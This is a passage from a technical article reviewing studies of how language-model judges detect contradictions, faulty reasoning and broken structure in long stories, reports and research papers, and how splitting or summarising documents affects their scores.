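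They found a similar asymmetry in perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. For Llama 3.1 70B on the original stories, a conflict with the setting raised the perplexity of the target sentence from 16.0 to 31.3, and a conflict with a trait raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The absolute increase was much larger for settings, but both kinds of conflict nearly doubled the perplexity. The proportional increase was larger for traits in two of the six models. Perplexity is therefore weak evidence of an asymmetry, and the probe results come from small sets of stories.

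The comparison with people is also uncertain. Readers took about as long to read the target sentences in setting stories (1,968 milliseconds) as in trait stories (1,914). But these averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show whether a contradiction slowed readers equally in both kinds of story.

If the asymmetry is real, it makes reports harder to judge. A 30 per cent fall in traffic is a plausible effect of a congestion charge, so a judge can tell that the figure is wrong only by checking it against section 2. General knowledge would help more if the report claimed a fall of 300 per cent, because traffic can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

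### Plot holes in stories of up to 4,000 words

Ahuja and colleagues tested detection on longer texts. They took a fact from the first act of an existing story, had a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. People then checked that the result contained an error. The main set has 414 stories with an average of 731 words, half of them altered. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, 97 of them altered.

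The judges knew what to look for. They had to decide whether a story contained a continuity error and, if so, identify the sentences that conflicted. Ahuja and colleagues report precision $P$ (the share of alarms raised on altered stories) and recall $R$ (the share of altered stories that raised an alarm). With $n_a$ altered and $n_o$ original stories, the false-alarm rate is

$$F = R \cdot \frac{n_a}{n_o} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

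The table uses this formula for false alarms. "Located" is the share of altered stories in which the judge also pointed to the right sentences. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Alarm, short | Located, short | False alarm, short | Alarm, long | Located, long | False alarm, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 64 | 31 | 77 | 33 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 63 | 51 | 15 | 49 | 30 | 31 |
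| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 87 | 72 | 41 | 81 | 46 | 70 |
| o1, medium effort | 42 | 32 | 2 | 29 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 45 | 33 | 18 | 48 | 21 | 37 |
| English students | 64 | – | 12 | – | – | – |

Measured by recall alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the long stories as on the short ones. But it also flagged errors in 64 per cent of the unaltered long stories, and it located the error in only a third of the altered ones. The gap between its true and false alarm rates shrank from 52 percentage points on the short stories to 13 on the long ones. The o1 model raised few false alarms but missed most of the errors.

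Adding a verifier, a second call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that checked each proposed error, halved the false alarms on both sets but also removed some correct alarms. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high was less useful. On the short stories, it used more than five times as many reasoning tokens, but its combined score for detecting and locating errors fell from 0.52 to 0.47. On the long stories, high effort led it to report an error in about nine out of ten originals.

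The two sets differ in genre as well as length, since only the short one includes myths, legends and historical fiction. Within the short set, however, all 14 models for which Ahuja and colleagues report correlations did slightly worse on longer stories, and the trend was statistically significant for 13. Some original stories may also have plot holes, which would make a few of the false alarms correct.

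The students mostly made mistakes by overlooking details, while the models more often misinterpreted details they had found, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. Tests of current models still need to measure false alarms as well as recall.

### Contradictions in factual and legal documents

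ContraDoc, a dataset from 2023, contains documents from several domains in which one sentence contradicts another. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that, on this dataset, GPT-4o flagged 79 per cent of the contradictory documents and 30 per cent of the consistent ones. Llama 3.2 90B flagged 61 and 34 per cent.

These rates would produce mostly false alarms if only one report in ten contradicted itself, even though they can look adequate on a dataset where about half the documents contain an error. Out of 1,000 reports, GPT-4o would correctly flag 79 and wrongly flag 267, so 23 per cent of its flags would be correct. Deducting points for each flag would therefore mostly lower the scores of consistent reports.

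A newer model did far better on a small test of business documents. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted contradictions between distant sections, each of which was acceptable on its own. For example, one clause in a license agreement sends all disputes to arbitration, while another sends disputes over termination to a court in Tokyo. In a follow-up on two other documents, a fund prospectus and a specification for a clinical platform, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed each document as a whole with extended reasoning switched off. It reported the planted contradictions in 70 of 80 cases (87.5 per cent).

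The result shows that a recent model can connect distant sections when asked to review a document, at least when the conflict is fairly blunt. But the 80 cases come from repeated reviews of only eight contradictions, so the 87.5 per cent detection rate may not hold for contradictions in general. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used an answer key to decide whether each review had identified the conflict.

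Contradictions that nobody planted are harder to detect. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) searched for them in specifications, the rules that developers write for how AI models should behave. Two methods that gave a model the entire specification produced no inconsistency that survived validation. The model often flagged tension between two passages but missed an exception that resolved it. In one case, it reported a conflict between permission to transform a user's text and a ban on certain content, although the permission explicitly covered such content.

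The study's own method compares groups of related rules and makes the model justify each conflict it reports. The model has to give a case that exposes the conflict, argue that nothing could satisfy both rules, and show that the context doesn't resolve the problem. Each validated inconsistency cost $11.12 to find this way, compared with $15.82 when the model checked the same groups of rules but didn't have to justify its reports. Requiring justification apparently saved money by preventing false reports.

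*When Stories Evolve* (2026) imposes similar conditions on judges of stories set in simulated worlds. A judge has to name the earlier fact and the later claim, explain why both can't be true, and identify the missing transition between them. A character can be in Paris in one chapter and Rome in the next if the story includes a journey. With these instructions, the majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7 per cent of the time.

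*LegalWiz* (2025) planted contradictions in machine-written legal documents, and human reviewers detected only 43 per cent of them. A test that relies on people to find contradictions may therefore count some of a judge's correct reports as false alarms.

### Stories of 8,000 to 100,000 words

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an automatic checker for machine-written stories with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini to search a story for five categories of error, such as contradictions in the timeline or in a character's abilities. It extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes the evidence for each contradiction.

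The checker was tested on 200 stories that another model wrote with 1,000 deliberate errors in total. It found 550 of them, and 88 per cent of its 622 reports matched a planted error. The test included no clean stories, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate comparable to those above. Some of the other 72 reports may point to real errors that the writing model made by accident.

Li and colleagues conclude that the checker substantially outperforms human experts, but their human baseline is weak. Two professional web novelists annotated the stories at a dollar per story and finished within two days. If the stories had at least 8,000 words, as in the rest of the benchmark, the set contained at least 1.6 million words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute takes about 107 hours, more than twice the 48 hours in two days. Professionals with enough time to read closely might do much better. Li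 and colleagues also report human recall as 17.1 per cent in the text but 13.9 per cent in the table.

The study also measured the distance between an established fact and its contradiction. On average, geographical contradictions spanned 31 per cent of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000, while shifts in narrative perspective spanned only 5 per cent. Contradictions between distant passages are therefore common in generated text. The study may also undercount them, because it measured only the contradictions that the checker found, and the checker may miss distant ones more often.

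The same kind of checking runs into trouble at greater lengths. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, applied the benchmark to stories of up to 100,000 words. For an early version of their writing system, the number of contradictions reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40 per cent when stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40 per cent again at 100,000. Over the whole range, the stories became five times as long but the number of reported contradictions rose only by a factor of

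$$5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 1.8$$

The longest stories would therefore have looked the most consistent. Wan and Chen think the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. Domhan and Zhu found the same pattern in translations, where lists of errors stopped growing with the text.

Their solution was to give the judge the full story but have it report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls within roughly the last 10,000 words. They also planted explicit contradictions and found that the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recalled them just as well with up to 100,000 words of preceding text. So distance alone need not stop a recent model from finding explicit contradictions when it knows what to look for and has a limited stretch of text to check. Implied contradictions may be harder to find, such as a bus calculation that assumes a rejected forecast without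 saying so.

### Finding a contradiction and lowering the score for it

In most of these tests, the judge is told to look for contradictions or other faults. A judge that finds a contradiction when asked to look for one may still miss it when giving a general score, or notice it without lowering the score.

De Langis and colleagues had models rate the short stories for both coherence and quality, so the two ratings can be compared directly. The contradiction lowered Llama 3.1 70B's coherence rating by 1.86 points out of 7 and its quality rating by 0.39 points. For Qwen3 8B, the drops were 1.17 and 0.31. Asking about coherence made the penalty about four or five times as large for the same texts and models. A small penalty for quality isn't necessarily a mistake, since a story with one contradiction can still be good, but a contradiction matters more in a report that a council will use to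 buy buses.

Wan and Chen make a similar comparison for long stories, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge consistency and to score writing quality out of 10. Across the 16 combinations of writing model, method and length from 10,000 to 100,000 words, the number of contradictions per 10,000 words ranged from 6.4 to 11.8, but average quality stayed between 8.9 and 9.3. Quality tended to be lower where contradictions were more frequent (correlation −0.62), but only by about 0.04 points for each additional contradiction per 10,000 words. Even that difference may come from other differences between the writing systems. The quality scores also cover the whole story, while the contradiction counts cover only its last part.

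A judge can agree with experts on the overall score and still miss contradictions they found. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. They missed most of the contradictions that human readers had found in the full papers, though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found some that the human reader had missed. The models still missed some when given only the relevant passages, so length wasn't the only obstacle. Yet their ratings of each paper's reliability didn't differ significantly from the experts'. The contradictions were minor, and missing them hardly affected the rating. A judge that agrees with experts on such papers could still misjudge one whose main conclusion depends on a contradiction.

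The two versions of the congestion report that differ only in section 7's traffic figure could test both whether a judge can find a contradiction and whether its grade reflects it. The judge would grade each version without any hint, then list the contradictions in each and grade them again. If only the second pair of grades differed, the judge could find the error but didn't look for it unprompted. If it listed the error and still gave both versions the same grade, it gave the error too little weight, and better detection wouldn't help.

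## Judging the order of sections and the progress of an argument

A report can be free of contradictions and still fail as an argument. Suppose the congestion report used the right traffic figure throughout, but put the bus calculation in section 2 and the forecast in section 7. Readers would reach the calculation before the figure it depends on. Researchers can test whether a judge responds to such faults by damaging the structure of a good document, leaving the individual passages intact, and checking whether the score falls.

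### Damaging the structure but not the passages

Imagine a judge that scores each section separately and adds up the results. For a document with sections $x_1$ to $x_n$, the score is

$$S = q(x_1) + q(x_2) + \dots + q(x_n)$$

where $q$ measures the quality of a section read on its own. This judge would give the same score to all 362,880 possible orders of the congestion report's nine sections, because shuffling them doesn't change the sum. Real judges are more complicated, but the formula gives the tests something to rule out.

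If a judge gives a document the same score after its sections are shuffled, it appears to give their order no weight. This is a fault only if the order matters. A survey of congestion charges in nine cities can cover the cities in almost any order, so people need to confirm that the shuffled version is worse. Researchers also have to renumber the headings and remove phrases such as "as the previous section showed", or a judge could detect the shuffling without following the argument, for example because section 4 comes before section 1. Keeping the first and last sections in place also helps, since a judge might otherwise score the document on its odd opening alone.

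Shuffling sentences is a much cruder test than shuffling sections. The congestion report has about 450 sentences, and so about 449 pairs of adjacent sentences. Randomly shuffling the sentences leaves only about two of these pairs adjacent on average, while shuffling whole sections separates at most eight. A judge that penalizes shuffled sentences may therefore be responding only to local coherence.

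Researchers can also remove a step that the argument needs, such as the paragraph in section 2 that settles on 12 per cent. Section 7 would then use a figure that nothing in the report supports. If the score stayed the same, either the judge didn't check where the figure came from or the missing support didn't affect its score. A lower score could be due to the report being shorter, so researchers also need to score a control copy, with an equally long passage removed on which nothing else depends.

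Reversing a conclusion needs a more elaborate control. If a report presents evidence for the charge and then recommends against it, a judge might lower the score merely because it favors congestion charges. Four versions solve this problem. They combine evidence for (+) or against (−) the charge with a conclusion for or against it. With the sign for the evidence first, the quantity of interest is

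$$I = (S_{++} + S_{--}) - (S_{+-} + S_{-+})$$

Each body of evidence and each conclusion appears once in each bracket. A judge that adds up separate section scores therefore gives $I = 0$, and so does one that scores a particular policy higher regardless of the argument. A positive value means the score depends on whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

The same idea works for replacing sections. Researchers could take two equally good reports on congestion charges in different cities, swap their seventh sections, and compare the total of the two scores before and after. Both totals cover the same eighteen sections, so only the fit between them differs. The researchers would have to change the city names to match, and both reports must be on the same topic. If a report on traffic were given a section on fisheries, a lower score would show only that the judge can recognize a change of subject.

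### Shuffled school essays

The clearest published result on shuffling comes from an earlier generation of software. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three neural networks that predict the grade a human rater would give a school essay. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10 per cent for SkipFlow, 2 per cent for MANN and 3 per cent for a model built on the language model BERT. Almost half of the changes were increases, although two professional raters who examined a sample of the altered essays agreed that the scores should have gone down.

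The small change in SkipFlow's scores is surprising because its designers built it to capture coherence and flow. To see what the models used instead, Singla and colleagues traced each score back to individual words and found that shuffling the sentences hardly changed how much each word contributed. In one demonstration, they kept only the most influential 40 per cent of an essay's words and put them in random order. The three models gave the result 26, 15 and 5 points out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the original essay.

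On ordinary essays, the same models agreed well with human raters. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.78. A meta-evaluation that used only ordinary essays would have missed the problem, because good wording and good organization presumably go together in most of them.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could identify nearly all the shuffled essays from their perplexity, so the disorder was easy to detect. The scoring models had learned to predict grades without using such information. Their failure shows that a scorer can agree with experts while ignoring order, and preference labels create the same risk for reward models. It doesn't show that current LLM judges ignore order, because the scoring models predate them and the essays averaged only 150 to 650 words.

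### Order and coherence in newer models

No published study appears to have shuffled the sections of long reports and given them to current LLM judges or reward models. The closest recent work uses passages of 100 to 400 words. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* damages 500 passages in nine ways, from shuffling the sentences to reversing a causal claim. Its control is a paraphrase of the same passages that keeps their meaning. The study then measures how far each altered set differs from a collection of human writing, compared with the ordinary variation between two human samples:

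$$z = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $s$ is the measured distance, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance between two human samples. A metric passes if $z$ is reliably higher for the damaged passages than for the paraphrases. The table shows some of the results. The values are comparable only within a row.

| Metric | Paraphrase (control) | Causal reversal | Contradiction | Shuffled sentences | Shuffled words |
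|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 46.9 |
| MAUVE, with GPT-2 features | 27.3 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| CHORD, with Qwen3.5-27B | 6.0 | 25.6 | 84.3 | 358 | 740 |

MAUVE, an established way of comparing collections of text, gives a value of 24.5 for shuffled sentences and 27.3 for harmless rewording. Without the paraphrases as a control, the 24.5 would look like a strong reaction to shuffling. CHORD, the study's own metric, distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrasing. It uses the hidden state of a language model at the end of a prompt that mentions the coherence of the passage and the order of its ideas.

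A recent model's hidden states therefore contain usable information about order and reasoning, at least in short passages. But CHORD compares hundreds of passages at once, which is easier than scoring one document, and shuffled sentences are partly a local fault. CHORD's signal was weakest for reversed causal claims, where a reader has to follow the reasoning.

A model can also keep track of the order of a text when that order makes no sense. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) asked two models which of two segments of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* came first. The researchers then shuffled the book in blocks of sentences, which disrupted the plot, and asked 600 such questions about each of four shuffled versions. Accuracy was about the same as with the original. A judge with this ability could know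 where each section of a shuffled report stood and still find nothing wrong with the order. The study did not test whether the models would object to the shuffled order, because it did not ask them to assess the book.

Asking for a separate coherence score doesn't help if almost every text gets full marks. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated one-sentence interpretations of statements from interviews with mathematics teachers. It gave 59 of a sample of 60 the highest coherence score. In its explanations, it usually described a response as logically cohesive if it contained no contradiction or explicit error in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interpretations often broke off mid-sentence, yet their average coherence score was 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters gave them an average of 4.06 for clarity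 and structure, the lowest of the five models that wrote interpretations.

A single sentence has no sections to put in order, so the result isn't direct evidence about long documents, but it does show a problem with how the judge interpreted the criterion. Shuffling a report's sections adds no contradictions, so a judge that treats coherence as the absence of contradictions could also give the shuffled version full marks.

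### Replaced sections in LongEval

*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of long-text generation in which models write research papers, blog posts and encyclopedia articles from a plan for each section. To check their judge, the researchers took papers written by Qwen2.5-72B and replaced a growing share of the sections with sections from other machine-written texts. Qwen2.5-72B also scored the results.

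The judge's score for following instructions fell from 88 to 52 as the share of replaced sections rose to 90 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge can identify changes in content and quality. However, the score is weak evidence about structure, because the judge compares each section with the corresponding part of the plan. A section from another text will usually fail that comparison whatever the rest of the paper contains.

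A simple calculation fits the whole decline. Suppose original sections score 88 on average and replacements score 48. If a share $p$ of the sections are replacements, the average is

$$88(1-p) + 48p = 88 - 40p$$

The value of 48 comes from matching the last row of the table, so the formula should be judged by how well it fits the rows in between.

| Sections replaced | Instruction following | Predicted by the formula | Consistency |
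|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| 10% | 85 | 84 | 82 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| 30% | 75 | 76 | 65 |
| 50% | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| 70% | 62 | 60 | 54 |
| 90% | 52 | 52 | 50 |

The prediction is never more than two points off. A judge that never saw two sections together could have produced these scores.

The consistency score is more informative because it is meant to measure how sections and paragraphs connect. It fell unevenly from 84 to 50. Replacing a tenth of the sections lowered it by only 2 points, and replacing a fifth lowered it by 6. The score then dropped by 13 points between 20 and 30 per cent. The judge seems to have penalised a few foreign sections lightly and several much more heavily, although even one section from another text leaves a paper badly broken.

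A change of topic could explain the declines in both consistency and instruction following. Wu and colleagues didn't include a version whose new sections covered the same subject, which would have separated the effect of a topic mismatch from that of a break in the argument. They also didn't test the original sections in a different order. The redundancy score only moved from 72 to 70, which is unsurprising because material from other texts is unlikely to repeat the rest of the paper.

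### Faulty reasoning planted in research papers

The most careful test of how well models judge arguments uses research papers and automatic reviewers, which are language-model systems that write a peer review and usually give a score. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) started from a simple model of a sound paper, in which the results must support the conclusions and the conclusions must support the main findings. They used GPT-4o-mini to break one of these links in papers accepted by major AI conferences.

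Some edits changed a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion. The rest weakened or negated a result so that the paper's conclusion no longer followed from it. In one paper, the edit lowered a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807. The control edits made only surface changes, such as switching between British and American spelling, adding small language errors, or moving tables to the end.

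The final set had 133 papers, with 391 versions containing broken reasoning and 540 control versions containing harmless edits. Twelve automatic reviewers assessed the originals and both kinds of altered version. The reviewers included general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with a reviewing prompt, a multi-agent system, and models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. No reviewer reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of these measures.

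To show that their method could detect a reaction, the researchers also simulated an ideal reviewer. It paraphrased an existing review of the original paper, adding a comment about the flaw and lowering the score for each damaged version. All three measures then showed a significant difference. But this check was easier than the real test, because the simulated reviews of a paper all paraphrased a single review, whereas the real reviewers wrote each one afresh. A real reviewer's statements about a paper and about a control version of it overlapped by only 27 to 57 per cent, depending on the reviewer.

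With so much variation, a modest reaction could go undetected. Suppose a reviewer catches one flaw in five and deducts a point each time, so that its average score falls by 0.2. If the change in score from one review to the next has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the comparison is roughly

$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{391}+\frac{1}{540}} \approx 0.10$$

This treats all versions as independent, although several come from each paper. The reviewer's reaction would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and less often after correcting for testing twelve reviewers. The study therefore rules out a large average reaction more convincingly than a small one.

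Some of the reviewers may also have missed the flaw because it was not in the text they received. Dycke and Gurevych cut each paper to the length a model can use effectively, and suspect that their longer prompt pushed important content out of the input for Phi-4, a small model. The flaws also varied in seriousness. Three researchers judged that about 90 per cent of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, but their agreement on this was low (0.20, where 1 is perfect). No human reviewers assessed the damaged papers under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many of the flaws a busy expert would have caught.

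*ProReviewer* (2026), a follow-up, counted individual errors instead of average effects, using 115 of the damaged papers. An error counted as detected if the review listed it among the weaknesses. Three reviewing systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a much newer and larger model than most of those in the original study, detected 15, 19 and 21 per cent. The ProReviewer system, which investigates a paper step by step and is built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, detected 27 per cent. With 115 papers, the difference between 27 and 21 per cent is about seven papers, so it is weak evidence that ProReviewer is better than the best of the other three.

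These detection rates are compatible with the earlier null result, since catching one flaw in five might not significantly change average scores. The three systems on the large model detected only 9 or 10 per cent of the altered findings, compared with 20 to 27 per cent of the altered conclusions. ProReviewer's failures were mostly overlooked inconsistencies between numbers and mistakes about the direction of cause and effect. In some cases it had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

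Current models do much better on easier errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types from statistical mistakes to unjustified generalization. Current models found the first set so easily that it was useless as a benchmark. The researcher had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the errors harder to find. A deleted step may be harder to detect because it leaves no strange sentence behind, only a later claim that lacks something it needs.

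The benchmark measures how many planted errors a system finds but not how many false ones it reports, so a system that flagged everything would score well. Even so, the result rules out any general claim that language models can't find flaws in full papers. It also shows how much results depend on the choice of errors. Dycke and Gurevych make a similar point about an earlier study in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40 per cent of errors. They argue that many of those errors, such as mistakes in standard formulas, tested recall and needed little reasoning about the paper itself.

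Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of faulty argument. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including circular reasoning, invalid implications and missing cases in a proof. *FLAWS* (2025) extracts a paper's main claims and alters its text to introduce conceptual errors that take expertise to spot. Both test whether systems can find the errors, not whether the errors lower a paper's overall grade.

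*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether a model can pick the sounder of two short, closely matched experiment designs, one of which has a planted flaw. The short designs remove length as a source of difficulty. Testing the same flaws in full papers as well would help to explain failures. If a model chose correctly between the designs but missed the flaws in the papers, its difficulty would be with finding or connecting the relevant passages rather than with judging why the flaws mattered. If it failed on both, length wouldn't be the main obstacle.

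### Comprehension of larger units of text

Two benchmarks suggest that models understand individual facts better than the relations between parts of a text, though neither tests whether models can judge quality. In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 4,682 items. When a single sentence supported an answer, the models identified it 93.6 per cent of the time, but when an answer needed several supporting sentences, they identified the right set 37.4 per cent of the time.

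Average accuracy was 31.0 per cent on tasks that involve the whole document: filling several gaps with the right sentences, putting subheadings in the right places and choosing the key sentences. Placing subheadings is the closest of these to judging the order of sections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at it, with 43.5 per cent accuracy on news articles and 55.5 per cent on how-to guides.

Part of this decline comes from the scoring rule, which requires the entire answer to be exactly right. Suppose a model has to fill five gaps and gets each one right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is

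$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A model could therefore do fairly well on each decision and still score 33 per cent. The choice of key sentences is also partly a matter of opinion, and the answer key for one of the two datasets comes from automatically matching sentences in a paper's introduction to its abstract. SCOP's results suggest that the larger tasks are harder, but the fall from 94 to 31 per cent exaggerates how much harder.

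GPT-4o sometimes answered correctly but gave the wrong supporting evidence. This happened in 2.3 per cent of cases when one sentence was enough to support the answer, and in 18.3 per cent when several were needed. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts when they can't find all the evidence. A judge might likewise give a report the right score without following its argument.

*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used much longer documents, United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged about 73 per cent on questions with a short answer in the text, but 21 per cent when they had to choose the sentence that belonged in a gap. The researchers examined items that most models got wrong and found that models often chose sentences with matching names, dates or connectives such as "however", even when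 the sentence didn't do what was needed at that point in the paragraph.

This is direct evidence that models rely on local cues, but the 21 per cent figure should be read with caution. The options appear to run from A to D, so guessing would give about 25 per cent. Models left some gaps unanswered, which explains part of the shortfall, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong options to be tempting. Mistral-Small-3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, scored 32.4 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 30.6. That would be odd if the task mainly measured comprehension.

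The answer key may also be too strict. In one example, a report says when a working group held its first session. According to the key, the next sentence should say that the group adopted its report on Algeria at its 15th meeting. Models often chose a sentence saying that the review of Algeria took place at the 11th meeting. Li and colleagues consider this repetitive, but a review has to come before the report on it, so the models' choice seems reasonable. Most of the evidence for filling a gap is in the neighboring sentences, so the task tests local coherence better than global coherence.

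For still larger units, MGAL measures overlap in wording with a reference text. The scores are about 15 for writing a missing paragraph and 19 for summarizing a report. They can't be compared with the accuracy figures, and a good paragraph in different words can score poorly.

Comprehension tests are also indirect evidence about judging because they supply the specific question, while a judge has to decide what to check and turn what it finds into a grade. A judge that misplaces a subheading could still recognize a badly organized report, because recognizing a problem can be easier than finding the one correct solution. A judge could also answer every question about an argument correctly and then base its score on the prose. Some models in the short-story study by de Langis and colleagues seem to have scored this way, since their ratings barely reflected contradictions that had affected how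 they processed the text.

### Do scores for long documents rest on local cues?

Current models respond to more than local cues. They easily found the first set of errors in the psychology papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 found most of the contradictions between distant sections in Fukui's business documents. The hidden states CHORD uses also distinguish reversed reasoning from harmless paraphrase, although only in short passages. But in the first two cases the models were told to look for faults, and CHORD doesn't involve a grade.

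A weaker claim is that judges rely mainly on local cues when asked only for an overall assessment. The essay scorers support this most clearly, since human raters confirmed that the shuffled essays deserved lower scores, but those systems are now of historical interest. The automatic reviewers, which are closer to current judges, wrote general reviews with no hint about the planted flaw, and broken reasoning had no measurable effect on their scores. ProReviewer reports cases in which a system noted a flaw but left it out of its verdict. The chemistry response that earned a high score for broad coverage while barely addressing the question also fits this pattern.

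Several other results fit either view. In LongEval, a judge would have lowered its scores whether it understood the whole paper or checked each section against its plan. Near-perfect coherence scores for single sentences may reflect a loose criterion or how little there is to criticize in one sentence. Poor results on SCOP and MGAL could come from weak comprehension of whole documents, strict scoring or flawed answer keys.

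The weaker claim is more likely true than false for the judges tested so far, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. It would be much less plausible if current judges, asked only for a grade, consistently marked down long reports with shuffled sections or mismatched conclusions but not the control versions.

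## Splitting or summarising the document before judging it

Judges tend to become less thorough as their input gets longer, so developers often split a long document into parts or condense it first. This makes each step easier, but it can remove the connections between parts that the score should reflect. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, tested four procedures on full-length novels. The procedures differ in how much of the rest of the book the judge can use at each step.

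### Four procedures

In single-pass judging, the judge reads the whole document and then writes a verdict. If the document fits in the context window, the judge has the exact wording of every claim and the order of all the chapters. But it has to find and connect the relevant passages without help, which judges often fail to do when they only have to give a grade.

In averaging, a program splits the text into chapters, has the judge score each one, and takes the mean. In the simplest version, the judge sees only one chapter at a time, so it can assess everything within a chapter but not how chapters relate to each other. Yang and Jin also give the judge the book's title, genres and premise, and a plot summary of the earlier chapters.

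In updating, the judge forms a verdict on the first chapter and revises that verdict after each later chapter. At every step it receives the new chapter, a summary of the story so far, and its own previous reviews and scores. The verdict after the last chapter is the verdict on the book. Earlier chapters can influence this final verdict only through the summary and the judge's previous reviews and scores.

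To summarise a long document, a model reads the chapters in order and revises a running summary. The judge then sees only the summary and a few excerpts. Yang and Jin use a plot summary of up to 1,000 words, profiles of the main characters, and some paragraphs that show the writing style. Their novels average 121,000 tokens, or about 91,000 words, so the plot summary is at most about 1 per cent as long as the average book. They instruct the model to note the time and setting whenever the narrative jumps, so the summary should preserve the plot's overall structure, but it will omit most details.

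### Why averaging can ignore the order of chapters

Suppose a novel has ten chapters, $c_1$ to $c_{10}$, and the judge scores each in isolation. The score for the book is

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q(c_i)$$

As with the judge that adds up section scores, the book gets the same score in all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders of its chapters.

If the judge also receives a summary $m_{i-1}$ of the chapters before chapter $i$, the score becomes

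$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q(c_i, m_{i-1})$$

When each chapter is judged alongside a summary of the chapters before it, moving a chapter changes its summary and can change its score. Suppose a novel has ten chapters, and each scores 8 in the original order. A detective identifies the killer in chapter 6 and arrests her in chapter 7. If those chapters are swapped, the arrest might score 5 because nothing yet justifies it, and the identification might score 6 because it comes too late. The average would drop from 8 to 7.5. It would stay at 8 if the summary were too vague to show what the detective knew.

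Averaging also shrinks the penalty for faults the judge does notice. A contradiction that lowers one chapter's score by 3 points lowers the average by 0.3 in a book of ten chapters and by 0.075 in a book of forty. In the congestion report, which has nine sections, the same deduction would lower the average by a third of a point, even though the error makes the council order far too many buses.

Because the summaries only cover earlier chapters, the judge also can't penalise chapter 2 for introducing a mysterious letter that the story never returns to. It could penalise the last chapter for this, but only if the summary still mentions the letter.

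### How a summary can hide a contradiction

After section 2 of the congestion report, a running summary might state that the report rejects a forecast of a 30 per cent fall in traffic and expects 12 per cent. As the model adds material from sections 3 to 6, it might shorten this to "traffic will fall". The bus calculations in section 7 then use the 30 per cent figure, and the new summary states that the report expects a 30 per cent fall and plans its bus services accordingly. A judge that receives only this summary can't find the contradiction, because the summary no longer mentions that section 2 rejected the 30 per cent forecast.

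The model might instead keep both figures and write that traffic will fall by 12 to 30 per cent. Because a good summary is supposed to make sense, a model may reconcile claims that conflict in the document.

Repeated rewriting makes such losses more likely. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has an 81 per cent chance of surviving four and a 14 per cent chance of surviving 39. A summary updated after every chapter of a forty-chapter novel is rewritten 39 times after the first chapter. Wan and Chen describe the same weakness in systems that write long stories from a rolling summary. The summary drops details that seemed minor but matter in a later chapter, and exact facts can change from one version to the next.

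Averaging and updating are less prone to this problem than summarizing because the judge still reads section 7 in full. It can catch the error if the summary it receives with section 7 includes the rejected figure.

### Reader ratings of 600 novels

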